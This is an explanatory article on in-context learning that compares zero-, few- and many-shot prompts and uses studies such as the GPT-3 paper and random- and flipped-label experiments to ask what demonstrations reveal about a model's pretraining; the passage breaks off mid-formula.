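# What Zero, Few and Many Examples Reveal About a Language Model's Pretraining

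## What zero, few and many examples mean

A large language model is a program that takes some text, called the prompt, and produces words that are likely to come next. The prompt can contain a question or an instruction, and can also include worked examples of the task, such as a few French phrases with their English translations, placed before the phrase that needs translating. Since 2020, researchers have measured how a model's score changes as the number of examples grows from none to a handful to hundreds.

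Researchers vary the number of examples in a prompt partly because examples often improve the answers, and partly to learn about the model's training. Companies do not fully disclose the text they train their models on, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour what it learned from that text. A model that does a task well with no examples must already have learned something useful, whether a general ability or remembered answers. If it does well only after fifty examples, it is much harder to say what it lacked.

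### Training, weights and prompts

In pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. Tokens are words or parts of words. Predicting them well requires more than a knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that begins to work out 347 × 28. To continue it correctly, a model needs some version of the procedure for long multiplication.

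A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, tends to extend documents rather than answer questions. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) prints what one base model, Ministral-3-8B, produced after the line "List three causes of World War I." The output looks like a page from a homework-help website, with user names and timestamps, but it doesn't list any causes of the war. In the next stage, post-training, developers adjust the weights again by training the model on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, and the model begins to answer questions.

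Examples in a prompt work differently because they don't change the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, called their effect in-context learning and contrasted it with fine-tuning, in which developers retrain a model on thousands of examples of one task. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds to later prompts, whereas the effect of examples in a prompt doesn't carry over to the next one. The effect can still be large. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which researchers made a base model act as a helpful assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

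*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the word "learning" misleading because the examples may only specify a task that uses skills already in the training data.

### One task, three prompts

Researchers call each worked example a demonstration, or a shot. Take the task of giving a word's opposite. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and the word in question:

```
Give the opposite of each word.
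rare →
```

A two-shot prompt adds two demonstrations:

```
Give the opposite of each word.
birth → death
late → early
rare →
```

A many-shot prompt is the same thing at greater length, here with 200 demonstrations:

```
Give the opposite of each word.
birth → death
late → early
rough → smooth
[197 more pairs]
rare →
```

No agreed number separates few from many. Brown and colleagues used "few-shot" for as many demonstrations as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. *PAL: Program-aided Language Models* (2022) puts the usual few-shot count "in the low single digits". *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) calls 25 and 50 demonstrations few and 100 and 200 many. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Jiang, Irvin and colleagues, 2024) counts anything under 100 as few and uses many-shot prompts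 with up to almost 2,000. A prompt with 100 demonstrations could therefore be few-shot in one paper and many-shot in another, so comparisons between papers have to use the number of demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues used "zero-shot" for prompts that give an instruction in plain language but no demonstrations. Other researchers use the term for prompts that do not state the task at all, and this difference matters a great deal. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) also points out that many supposedly zero-shot tasks are close to things in the enormous training text, so it is unclear what counts as genuinely zero-shot.

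### What a demonstration can do

A demonstration can show the form of the answer. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in cases such as a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might not know which columns to include without a sample. Automatic scoring makes this worse, because a program that accepts only the word "positive" will mark "the reviewer liked it" as an error.

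A demonstration can also show which task the person wants. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that this was most of what demonstrations did for GPT-3. They tested translation from French to English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. When they reproduced OpenAI's zero-shot prompt on Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, it scored 18.7. A plainer layout, with "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 without demonstrations. OpenAI's layout with ten demonstrations scored 27.9. A few sentence pairs can hardly teach a model French, so the knowledge must have been in the weights, and the plainer layout was enough to indicate the task. The evidence covers only one task, though, and OpenAI had published a score of 38.3 with 64 demonstrations, higher than any Reynolds and McDonell obtained.

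An instruction can also specify the task, but it seems to act on the model somewhat differently than demonstrations do. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, identified the 20 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the prompt to another) that mattered most when a model got its task from demonstrations, and the 20 that mattered most when it got the same task from an instruction. The two sets shared 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. The paper also concludes that base models can already follow demonstrations but need post-training to follow instructions. A base model may therefore fail a zero-shot prompt because it does not follow the instruction, even if it knows the subject.

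Sometimes demonstrations supply a link between input and answer that pretraining did not. Suppose a researcher labels film reviews 0 or 1 and randomly chooses which number means positive for every prompt. The model can then learn only from the demonstrations whether a glowing review is a 0 or a 1. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task learning. They distinguish it from task recognition, in which a model uses demonstrations to identify a familiar task and then applies what it learned in pretraining.

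Finally, examples can prompt a model to reproduce text it has memorised. Golchin and colleagues gave GPT-4 items from public datasets, each split into an opening and an ending, followed by the opening of one more item. For some items, the model supplied the ending word for word. A higher score may therefore reflect remembered items.

One demonstration can serve several of these purposes at once. The line "birth → death" shows that the answer is a single lower-case word and suggests that the task is opposites. It might also lead the model to recall a vocabulary exercise from its training text.

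### The parts of a shot curve

A shot curve plots a model's score against the number of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues drew early ones and called them "in-context learning curves". Only the number of demonstrations should change along the curve. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), for example, uses one fixed instruction with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. For each count above zero, the researchers draw ten sets of demonstrations, balance the labels within each set where they can, and report the average and spread of the scores.

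The starting score is the score with no demonstrations. The first jump is the rise in score from adding one or two demonstrations. It often reflects recognition of the format and task, since a single example can make both clear.

After that the counts usually double from point to point, and researchers plot the score against the logarithm of the count. If the points then fall on a straight line, the score follows roughly

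score(k) ≈ a + b · log₂ k

where k is the number of demonstrations, a is the one-shot score and b is the slope, the number of points gained each time k doubles. (Zero has no logarithm, which is one reason to read the starting score separately.) Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, kept improving in this way on many datasets up to the largest count they tried.

Improvement with more examples is not safe evidence that a model is learning the task. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) develops a theory in which demonstrations let a model retrieve tasks it met in pretraining, or tasks similar to them or composed from them, and retrieval becomes more reliable as demonstrations accumulate. Under this theory, performance could improve a lot without the model learning anything new.

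A plateau is the stretch where more demonstrations stop helping, and its position depends on the task. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, models sorting text into two classes levelled off at about 16 to 32 demonstrations, while models sorting it into many classes showed no clear plateau even at 128. A plateau can mean that the model already had what the task required. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) offers this explanation for GPT-4.1, which gained nothing on academic tests from more than a few demonstrations.

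Its many-shot scores there were lower than its few-shot scores, partly because it made more errors in the format of its answers. Such a decline is the last feature to look for, and it can also occur with fewer examples. With the plain French and English layout, Reynolds and McDonell saw Curie's score drop from 33.3 with no demonstrations to 27.6 with one, then recover to 33.4 with ten. In the outputs, they found the model treating the single example as part of a continuing story.

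### A curve for antonyms

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) studies how one AI model can edit the weights of another. For comparison, it includes accuracy curves for an unedited model, which make a good worked example. The model is the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million weights and is very small by current standards. The prompt contains no instruction, only "Input:" and a word, then "Output:" on the next line. Any demonstrations come first in the same layout. An answer counts as correct if its first line matches the expected word or one of a few accepted variants. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three random splits of the data, and the test words are the same for every number of demonstrations.

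| Demonstrations | Antonym | Country to capital | Present to past tense | English to French | Double a number | Add seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 30.8 | 60.2 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 58.5 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 86.7 | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 83.2 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 86.6 | 50.3 | 56.9 |
| 8 | 90.4 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 87.2 | 72.4 | 68.4 |
| 16 | 93.8 | 96.5 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 79.8 | 83.6 |
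| 32 | 95.5 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 87.3 | 81.0 | 82.9 |

The antonym curve starts at zero and rises 30.8 points with one demonstration. The next two doublings add 27.7 and 24.7 points, so the curve is close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis up to four demonstrations. Later doublings add only 7.2, 3.4 and 1.7 points. The curve never declines, and it may be leveling off at 95.5%, near the top of the scale. Some of the remaining errors may not be errors of vocabulary, because many words have more than one reasonable opposite and the list of accepted answers is short.

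The 0.0 is more likely due to the prompt than to the model not knowing the opposite of "rare". Nothing in "Input: rare, Output:" mentions opposites, and Skianis and Likas report that the unedited model usually copied the input, which is a sensible way to continue such a text.

The rest of the curve supports this reading. With four demonstrations, the model gave the right opposite for 83.2% of the test words, which number well over a hundred and are not among the demonstrated inputs. Even if a few test words appeared as answers in the demonstrations, the four word pairs could have supplied only a few of the correct opposites, so the others came from pretraining.

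The starting score has little to do with vocabulary in other models, too. On the same bare prompt, Qwen2.5-7B gave 11.6% correct antonyms, Qwen2.5-14B 27.9%, Llama-3.2-1B 30.5% and Mistral-7B 43.7%. With 16 demonstrations, all four scored between 98.4% and 100%, so they handle these words about equally well despite an almost fourfold difference in starting scores.

The most direct evidence comes from a control experiment in the same paper. Skianis and Likas wrote a script that runs the 0.5B model with and without demonstrations and measures the average shift that the demonstrations cause in its internal state at the end of the prompt. The script then changes 2,688 numbers in the weights so that the model adds this shift whenever it encounters the "Input:" and "Output:" layout. Without any demonstrations, the edited model scored 83.9% on antonyms, up from 0.0% before the edit. Since the shift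 is practically the same for every word, it cannot contain a list of opposites, so it must be switching the model to a task for which the words were already there. The same edit scored 37.5% on French and almost nothing on the two arithmetic tasks. Accuracy on those tasks also climbs more slowly as examples are added, so demonstrations may be doing more there than identifying the task. But Skianis and Likas tuned the script only lightly, and a better script might have scored higher.

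They did not run a zero-shot prompt that states the task in words, so we can't tell from their curve how much of the first jump a plain instruction would have produced. An instruction might have produced fairly little of it in a small base model, given what Davidson and colleagues found about instructions and post-training.

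## GPT-3 and the first comparison of zero, one and few examples

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. The company's previous model, GPT-2, could attempt language tests without training on them, but it often did badly. It answered only 4% of the factual questions in Natural Questions correctly. Brown and colleagues built a model more than a hundred times larger and gave it most of their tests with no examples in the prompt, with one, and with several dozen.

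### Three conditions and eight models

The zero-shot prompt was an instruction alone. The one-shot prompt added a single solved example, which is roughly how people brief workers on a crowdsourcing site. The few-shot prompt contained 64 examples for trivia and translation, 50 for arithmetic and 100 for word puzzles. For each test item, the researchers drew new random examples from the task's training set. More examples usually but not always helped, so where a task had separate development and test sets, the researchers tried a few counts on the development set and used the best one on the test set. This can slightly inflate the few-shot score.

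Testing with zero, one and few examples gives only three points on a curve. The paper plots results for the numbers of examples in between only for a word puzzle and for SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding.

The researchers also trained seven smaller models, the smallest of which had 125 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. All eight processed 300 billion tokens in training and accepted equally long prompts, so differences in their scores are mostly due to size.

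### Four kinds of task

The table gives GPT-3's scores on a selection of the tests. Translation scores are BLEU; the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | One | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Trivia: WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Trivia: Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| French to English | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Romanian to English | 19.9 | 38.6 | 39.5 |
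| English to Romanian | 14.1 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Rotate letters back into place | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but first and last letters | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reverse a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-3 answered the trivia questions without documents, so the answers had to come from its weights. The examples were other questions with their answers, and 64 of those will rarely contain the answer to a new one, yet on WebQuestions they nearly tripled the score. Most of the extra correct answers must therefore have been in the weights already, and the zero-shot prompt failed to bring them out. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of answer they call for, were unlike GPT-3's training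 text. TriviaQA seems to have suited the model better. GPT-3 scored 64.3% there without examples, well above the 50.1% of T5-11B, a Google model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions without documents.

Each word puzzle gives the model a distorted English word to restore, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession" or "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". The test words were the 10,000 most frequent English words of 5 to 14 letters, so GPT-3 had surely seen them in training. It had probably not seen the puzzles, so the prompt had to supply more, namely which distortion to undo and perhaps how. Tokens make the puzzles harder, since a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average and the model has to work out the letters inside it.

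The curve for rotated letters (3.7, 21.7, 37.9) looks much like the curve for WebQuestions (14.4, 25.3, 41.5). The examples may be supplying a rule for the rotated letters, but they can't be supplying the facts needed for WebQuestions. We can't tell what the examples contribute from the shape of a curve without also knowing what the task requires.

Translation, like trivia, depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining. Of the 19.6 points that GPT-3 gained on Romanian to English, 18.7 came with the first example, and one sentence pair can't teach a model Romanian. From English to Romanian, the score levelled off at about 21, even with 64 examples. English made up 93% of the training text, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer, which OpenAI had developed for almost entirely English text, hurt GPT-3's Romanian.

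Arithmetic falls in between. A model could have memorised sums, but the researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit addition problems in the training text. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also looked like errors in calculation. One example raised its accuracy on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%, but a single example could hardly have taught it to add.

### How the gap changed with model size

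Brown and colleagues averaged 42 benchmarks and found that few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. They took this as a possible sign that larger models are better at using examples, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous measure. The individual tasks are more mixed. This table gives the number of points that each model gained between the zero-shot and few-shot prompts:

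| Task | 125 million weights | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated letters | 4.0 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| WebQuestions | 3.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 1.3 | 40.1 | 23.1 |

In LAMBADA, the model supplies the last word of a passage. Unlike the zero-shot prompt, the few-shot prompt presented this as filling in a blank, so that the examples would show that the answer was a single word. Moving from the zero-shot to the few-shot prompt raised GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but cut the smallest model's roughly in half. With one example, every model did worse than with none, perhaps because the models need several examples to recognize the pattern.

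On TriviaQA and two-digit addition, the gap widened and then narrowed because the zero-shot score caught up. Without examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got 15.4% of the two-digit sums right and GPT-3 got 76.9%. A large gap can therefore mark a middle stage, in which a model has an ability but needs help to apply it. The tiny gaps at the left of the table are not very informative, because the smallest model could barely do most of these tasks with or without examples.

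Smaller versions of GPT-3 also responded to examples. The second smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored 2.7 on Romanian-to-English translation with no examples, 15.4 with one and 20.7 with 64. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that in-context learning originally emerged in models with around 100 billion parameters, but that may be the size at which people first noticed it.

### Learning a task or recognising it

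Despite their title, Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 new tasks. They say in a footnote that their terms are meant to be neutral on the question, and in the paper's limitations they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text contained examples just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns a skill from scratch. They thought GPT-3's place on this range probably varied from task to task. They wrote that translation "clearly must be learned during pretraining", while word puzzles and the use of invented words seemed the most likely to be learned from scratch.

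Within days of the paper's release, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that it did not do enough to separate these possibilities. Arithmetic seemed a particularly bad choice. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from text, examples could only show it that addition was wanted, and it should not need fifty of them for that. nostalgebraist could think of only trick systems that the fiftieth sum would rule out and the first forty-nine would not, such as ordinary addition in which "52" means 37.

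The two-digit addition scores are consistent with this, since going from one example to fifty added 0.4 points. But the same change added 14.9 points on three-digit addition. Extra examples could also lower the score, as with the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 73.0% of two-digit sums right with one example and only 55.5% with fifty. Neither result looks much like a model gradually learning to add.

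nostalgebraist also complained that the SuperGLUE curve was "a pretty flat line" after the first example, whereas Brown and colleagues described it as rising steadily. GPT-3's average went from 58.2 with no examples to 68.9 with one and 73.2 with 32. Both descriptions are defensible, but the first example added more than twice as much as the next 31 together.

### Reynolds and McDonell's experiment

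In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell called this kind of recognition "task location". If examples only point to a task the model has already learned, a clear enough prompt should work without them.

On French to English, they tried the plain layout with its "French:" and "English:" labels and a second prompt that set up a small story. It announced that "A French phrase is provided", gave the phrase, and continued: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". The idea is that a text with that opening can hardly continue with anything except a good translation. They ran both prompts on Babbage and Curie, which OpenAI offered through its paid service and which Reynolds and McDonell took to be the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models. The scores are BLEU:

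| Prompt | Examples | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, as published | 0 | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| | 1 | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| | 64 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's, rerun by Reynolds and McDonell | 0 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| | 1 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| | 10 | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels | 0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| | 1 | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| | 10 | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator | 0 | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Babbage and Curie both did about as well with plain labels and no examples as with ten examples. On both models, the translator story with no examples beat OpenAI's layout with ten. So the zero-shot scores in the GPT-3 paper were low partly because of the prompt, at least on this task.

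Given OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, the models often didn't attempt a translation. They continued with another French sentence, or printed blanks as if for a student to fill in. BLEU averages these non-attempts with the real translations, which lowers the score for reasons that have little to do with how well the model knows French. Reynolds and McDonell predicted that without the non-attempts, the scores for zero and 64 examples would be close. They did not test this, but they recommended that benchmarks report scores with and without them.

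OpenAI's published scores with 64 examples are higher than the best zero-shot scores by 5 points on Curie and almost 10 on Babbage, so the examples may do more than locate the task. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't run 64 examples because of limits on the service. Their reruns of OpenAI's one-shot prompt also scored 7 to 10 points below the published figures, perhaps because the service had changed. The gap at 64 examples could therefore come from the extra examples or from a difference in the models or settings.

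Translation was also the easiest case for Reynolds and McDonell's argument, because Brown and colleagues had already said that GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining. Reynolds and McDonell write that better formatting would improve most of the GPT-3 paper's worst zero-shot results, particularly in question answering, but they give no scores for those tests or for word puzzles.

Later work on translation and factual knowledge mostly supports them. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of few-shot learning for machine translation* (2023), a model trained without paired translations beat the best system from a 2021 news translation competition after being given five good English–Chinese examples. Other researchers have replaced the examples with an internal signal, much as Skianis and Likas did. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), adding such a signal, called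 a task vector, to zero-shot runs raised scores from 6.6 to 63.3 on knowledge tasks and from 8.6 to 62.1 on translation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists task location among the ordinary explanations of in-context learning.

### Back to the word puzzles

In its strict form, the location argument holds that a model can only select from tasks it already knows. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) points out that such a model should do no better than random guessing on a task its training text did not contain. After 100 examples, GPT-3 restored 67.2% of the words with inserted symbols, while random guessing among thousands of words would restore almost none. So either GPT-3's training text contained this kind of puzzle, or GPT-3 did more than select a task it already knew.

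Brown and colleagues thought the puzzles were unlikely to be in the training text but could not be certain. When they checked the text for overlaps with the reversal and anagram puzzles, they mostly found trivial matches, such as "kayak = kayak".

A looser form of the argument is still consistent with this result. GPT-3 had learned how English words are spelled, and a lot of web text contains typing errors and stray characters. One example might be enough for the model to combine these familiar things, which would fit the jump from 8.3% to 45.4% when a single example was given. But almost any task consists of familiar parts, so it is hard to say what result would count against this looser form.

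The later examples don't show whether GPT-3 was learning the tasks, either. Between one and 100 examples, its scores on the symbol, rotation and scrambling puzzles rose by about half or more, which could be learning. But Reynolds and McDonell point out that a long run of examples also makes it less plausible that the text will break the pattern, and on WebQuestions the later examples helped just as much without teaching any facts.

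The strangest result is on reversed words, where GPT-3 got 0.4% right with a hundred examples like "stcejbo = objects", enough to make the rule obvious to any reader. It may have identified the rule and been unable to carry it out on tokens. Whatever the reason, the examples could not teach the model a simple operation it lacked.

The best evidence that GPT-3 took something new from a prompt may be a small demonstration with invented words. The researchers defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about getting one from an uncle and loving to play it at home. The meaning can't have come from pretraining. nostalgebraist thought this more remarkable than most of the paper and was baffled that the researchers tried only a handful of words. The demonstration isn't quite a test of examples, though, because the new information came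 from a definition. *CL-bench* (2026) distinguishes between showing a model the pattern of a task and giving it new knowledge to reason with.

The two explanations might not describe different kinds of model. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a toy model that is given a few inputs and outputs and has to infer the hidden rule connecting them. Its training covers only a small number of rules, 16 in one experiment. The best strategy on the training data is to assume that every new prompt uses one of those rules, which is pure task location. But the model first learns the average rule, then comes close to a general method that also works on unseen rules, and only later memorises the training set. If training stops before it memorises, the model can infer a rule that was not in its training data. The toy case shows that the amount of training can determine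 whether a model locates a known rule or learns a new one, though whether anything similar happens in a language model is a separate question.

Nobody could be sure what was in GPT-3's training data, so the puzzles it was tested on could not show whether it was using the prompt or recalling its training. Later researchers built tasks that could be solved only with information from the prompt. Some swapped the labels on a familiar task, so a remembered answer would be wrong. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) goes further and uses invented words and rules that appear nowhere except in the examples.

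## Replacing the labels to separate recognising a task from learning it

Researchers can separate task recognition from task learning by replacing the labels in a prompt. Suppose the prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each marked positive or negative. A model that only recognises the task should do about as well with wrong labels as with correct ones, while a model that learns from the examples should follow whatever labels they contain.

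### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan and colleagues ran the central experiment of this kind. They gave models the same sort of prompt with three kinds of label, which for film reviews would look like this:

| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | positive | negative | 1 |
| I wanted my money back | negative | negative | 0 |
| The best thing I saw all year | positive | positive | 1 |
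| Two hours of nothing | negative | positive | 0 |

Random labels isolate task recognition. The prompt still shows that the texts are reviews and that the answers are "positive" and "negative", but the pairing of reviews with labels carries no information, so any score above guessing has to come from pretraining.

Abstract labels are meant to isolate task learning. Pan's team replaced the label words with numbers, letters or symbols, and cut any wording that hinted at the task, such as "Sentiment:". They found that the model tended to associate even "0" with the negative class, so they randomly chose which number stood for which class in each prompt. The separation isn't perfect, because the model can still recognise that the texts are film reviews, and an obvious way to divide reviews is into positive and negative.

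The experiments used 16 classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, topic, stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. The models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and Meta's LLaMA and OPT families, and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights. Each prompt had 8, 16 or 32 examples.

With random labels, accuracy stayed flat as the number of examples or the size of the model increased. With eight examples, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT model beat it by about 5.

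The curves for abstract labels were also flat in the small models, and mostly lower than those for random labels, but they rose in the large models. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. With 32, the largest models scored well above their results with random labels. LLaMA's largest model also improved with more examples but stayed below its score with correct labels. The OPT curves varied a lot with the prompt wording, which the team attributed to possible undertraining.

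An ordinary shot curve uses only correct labels, so it combines the effects of recognising the task and learning it. In Pan's small models, correct labels gave almost no improvement over random ones, so the examples mostly helped the models recognise the task. In the large models, the gap between correct and random labels widened as examples were added, and that widening is roughly the effect of learning from the input-label pairs.

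GPT-3's curve for abstract labels was steeper on sentiment tasks than on inference tasks, where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Numbers and letters worked better as labels than symbols such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common in training text. If so, pretraining affects how well even arbitrary labels work.

### Random labels that barely hurt

Pan's team took the idea of random labels from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which had a more surprising result. The study tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In some cases, the models kept more than 90% of the improvement from the examples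 even when every label was wrong.

Other changes hurt performance far more. When the researchers replaced the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source, most setups lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the label words with random English words, models that had to produce the label lost 5 to 16. Giving only the texts or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. So the examples seem to have helped by showing what kind of text to expect, what the possible answers were and how to lay them out.

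Min and colleagues concluded that if the models could match reviews to labels without using the pairs, they must have learned the match from ordinary text during pretraining, so their zero-shot scores understate what they can do. Examples might therefore not help on a task whose answers the model cannot already link to its inputs. They wrote that, on a strict definition of learning, models "do not learn new tasks at test time", but accepted that adapting to a format could count as learning in a looser sense.

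There were some large exceptions to their averages. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 14 points.

### Flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used examples that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. They reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative", but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual score, and one that followed it would fall below 50%.

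With 16 examples per class, the accuracy of small models barely changed. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that reversed all its usual answers would have scored 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 followed the new labelling most of the time. The largest original GPT-3 model dropped only to chance, so the examples stopped it from reliably giving its usual answers but didn't get it to follow the new labelling.

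That last result doesn't contradict Pan's finding that the same GPT-3 model did well with abstract labels such as "0" and "1". Only reversed labels require the model to act against the meaning of the words.

The same study tested the effect of instruction tuning, a form of post-training on many tasks written as instructions, by comparing Google's PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. When the labels were "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. When the labels were reversed, PaLM scored as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Instruction tuning had made the models better at learning new labels but less able to override the usual meaning of familiar ones. A chat model's resistance to reversed labels may therefore come from post-training as much as from pretraining.

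Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked more closely at the curves. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token at every point in a prompt, so one long prompt yields a prediction for each label in it, based on the examples before that label. A single run therefore gave them a full curve, from no examples to the limit of the prompt. They recorded both the probability the model assigned to the right label and whether that label was its top prediction.

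By this measure, random labels hurt performance in almost every case where a model could do the task at all. The largest model, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine datasets. The damage often didn't show up in accuracy, because a model can go from 95% to 60% sure of an answer without changing it.

With reversed labels, the models learned enough to beat guessing, but their predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels. This gap had stopped closing by the time the prompt was full. Stating in the prompt that the labels were reversed helped only at first.

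Kossen and colleagues therefore rejected two of Wei and colleagues' main findings, that small models ignore reversed labels and that large ones override their training. But the two teams did not test the same models. The clearest reversals in Wei's study came from text-davinci-002 and the larger PaLM models, the largest of which has 540 billion weights.

### Model size and the number of examples

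The teams' different models and numbers of examples explain much of the disagreement. Five of the six models Min's team tested had 13 billion weights or fewer, and the team could afford to run GPT-3 on only six datasets. With small models and few examples, Pan's team also found little difference between random and correct labels.

More examples alone didn't change this in the older small models. Min and colleagues varied the number of examples in models under 13 billion weights, and random labels lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.6 points, apart from one noisier result with four examples. Pan's small models did about equally well with 8, 16 or 32 examples. The gap appeared only when a large model was given a longer prompt.

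These sizes are not fixed thresholds. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) extended Min's experiment beyond 32 examples on newer models that accept longer prompts, and found that errors began to rise at much smaller example counts with random labels than with correct ones. The models included Mistral 7B, which is smaller than several of the models that had seemed insensitive to labels in 2022.

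Neither model size nor the number of examples explains two remaining differences. First, probabilities can change when accuracy does not, as Kossen's curves show. Second, when a model is already close to guessing, as small models often are on inference tasks, random labels can't make its performance much worse.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, studied how the two abilities develop by testing Pan's three kinds of label on copies of models saved at intervals during pretraining. In every model they examined, the score with random labels at times rose while the score with abstract labels fell, or the reverse. They call this competition. Its average intensity mostly fell as models got larger, and models with more competition tended to end up worse at using examples (a correlation of −0.59).

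The word "competition" may be too strong. Two scores that varied independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, and in most of the models the share of opposite moves was not far from what chance could produce. The trend with size is harder to attribute to chance, and it is consistent with a larger model having the capacity for both abilities.

### A Bayesian account

One theory treats recognising a task and learning it as the same process running for different lengths of time. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) starts from the fact that a document usually sticks to one kind of content. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that has identified the text as a biography can predict what comes next. In a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi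 was Indian", "Marie Curie was", each example is evidence about which pattern from pretraining applies, and the model answers according to the patterns that the examples make most probable.

The calculation is simple for reversed labels. Suppose that, before reading any examples, a model gives the reversed labelling a probability of 1% and the ordinary one 99%. This starting belief is called the prior. Suppose also that the model expects labels to follow whichever rule is in force nine times out of ten. A glowing review marked "negative" is then nine times as probable under the reversed rule as under the ordinary one. Each such example multiplies the odds by nine:

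- At the start, the odds for the reversed rule are 1 to 99, a probability of 1%.
- After one example they are 9 to 99, or about 8%.
- After two they are 81 to 99, or 45%.
- After three they are 729 to 99, or 88%.

If p is the prior probability of the reversed rule and n the number of examples, the general formula is

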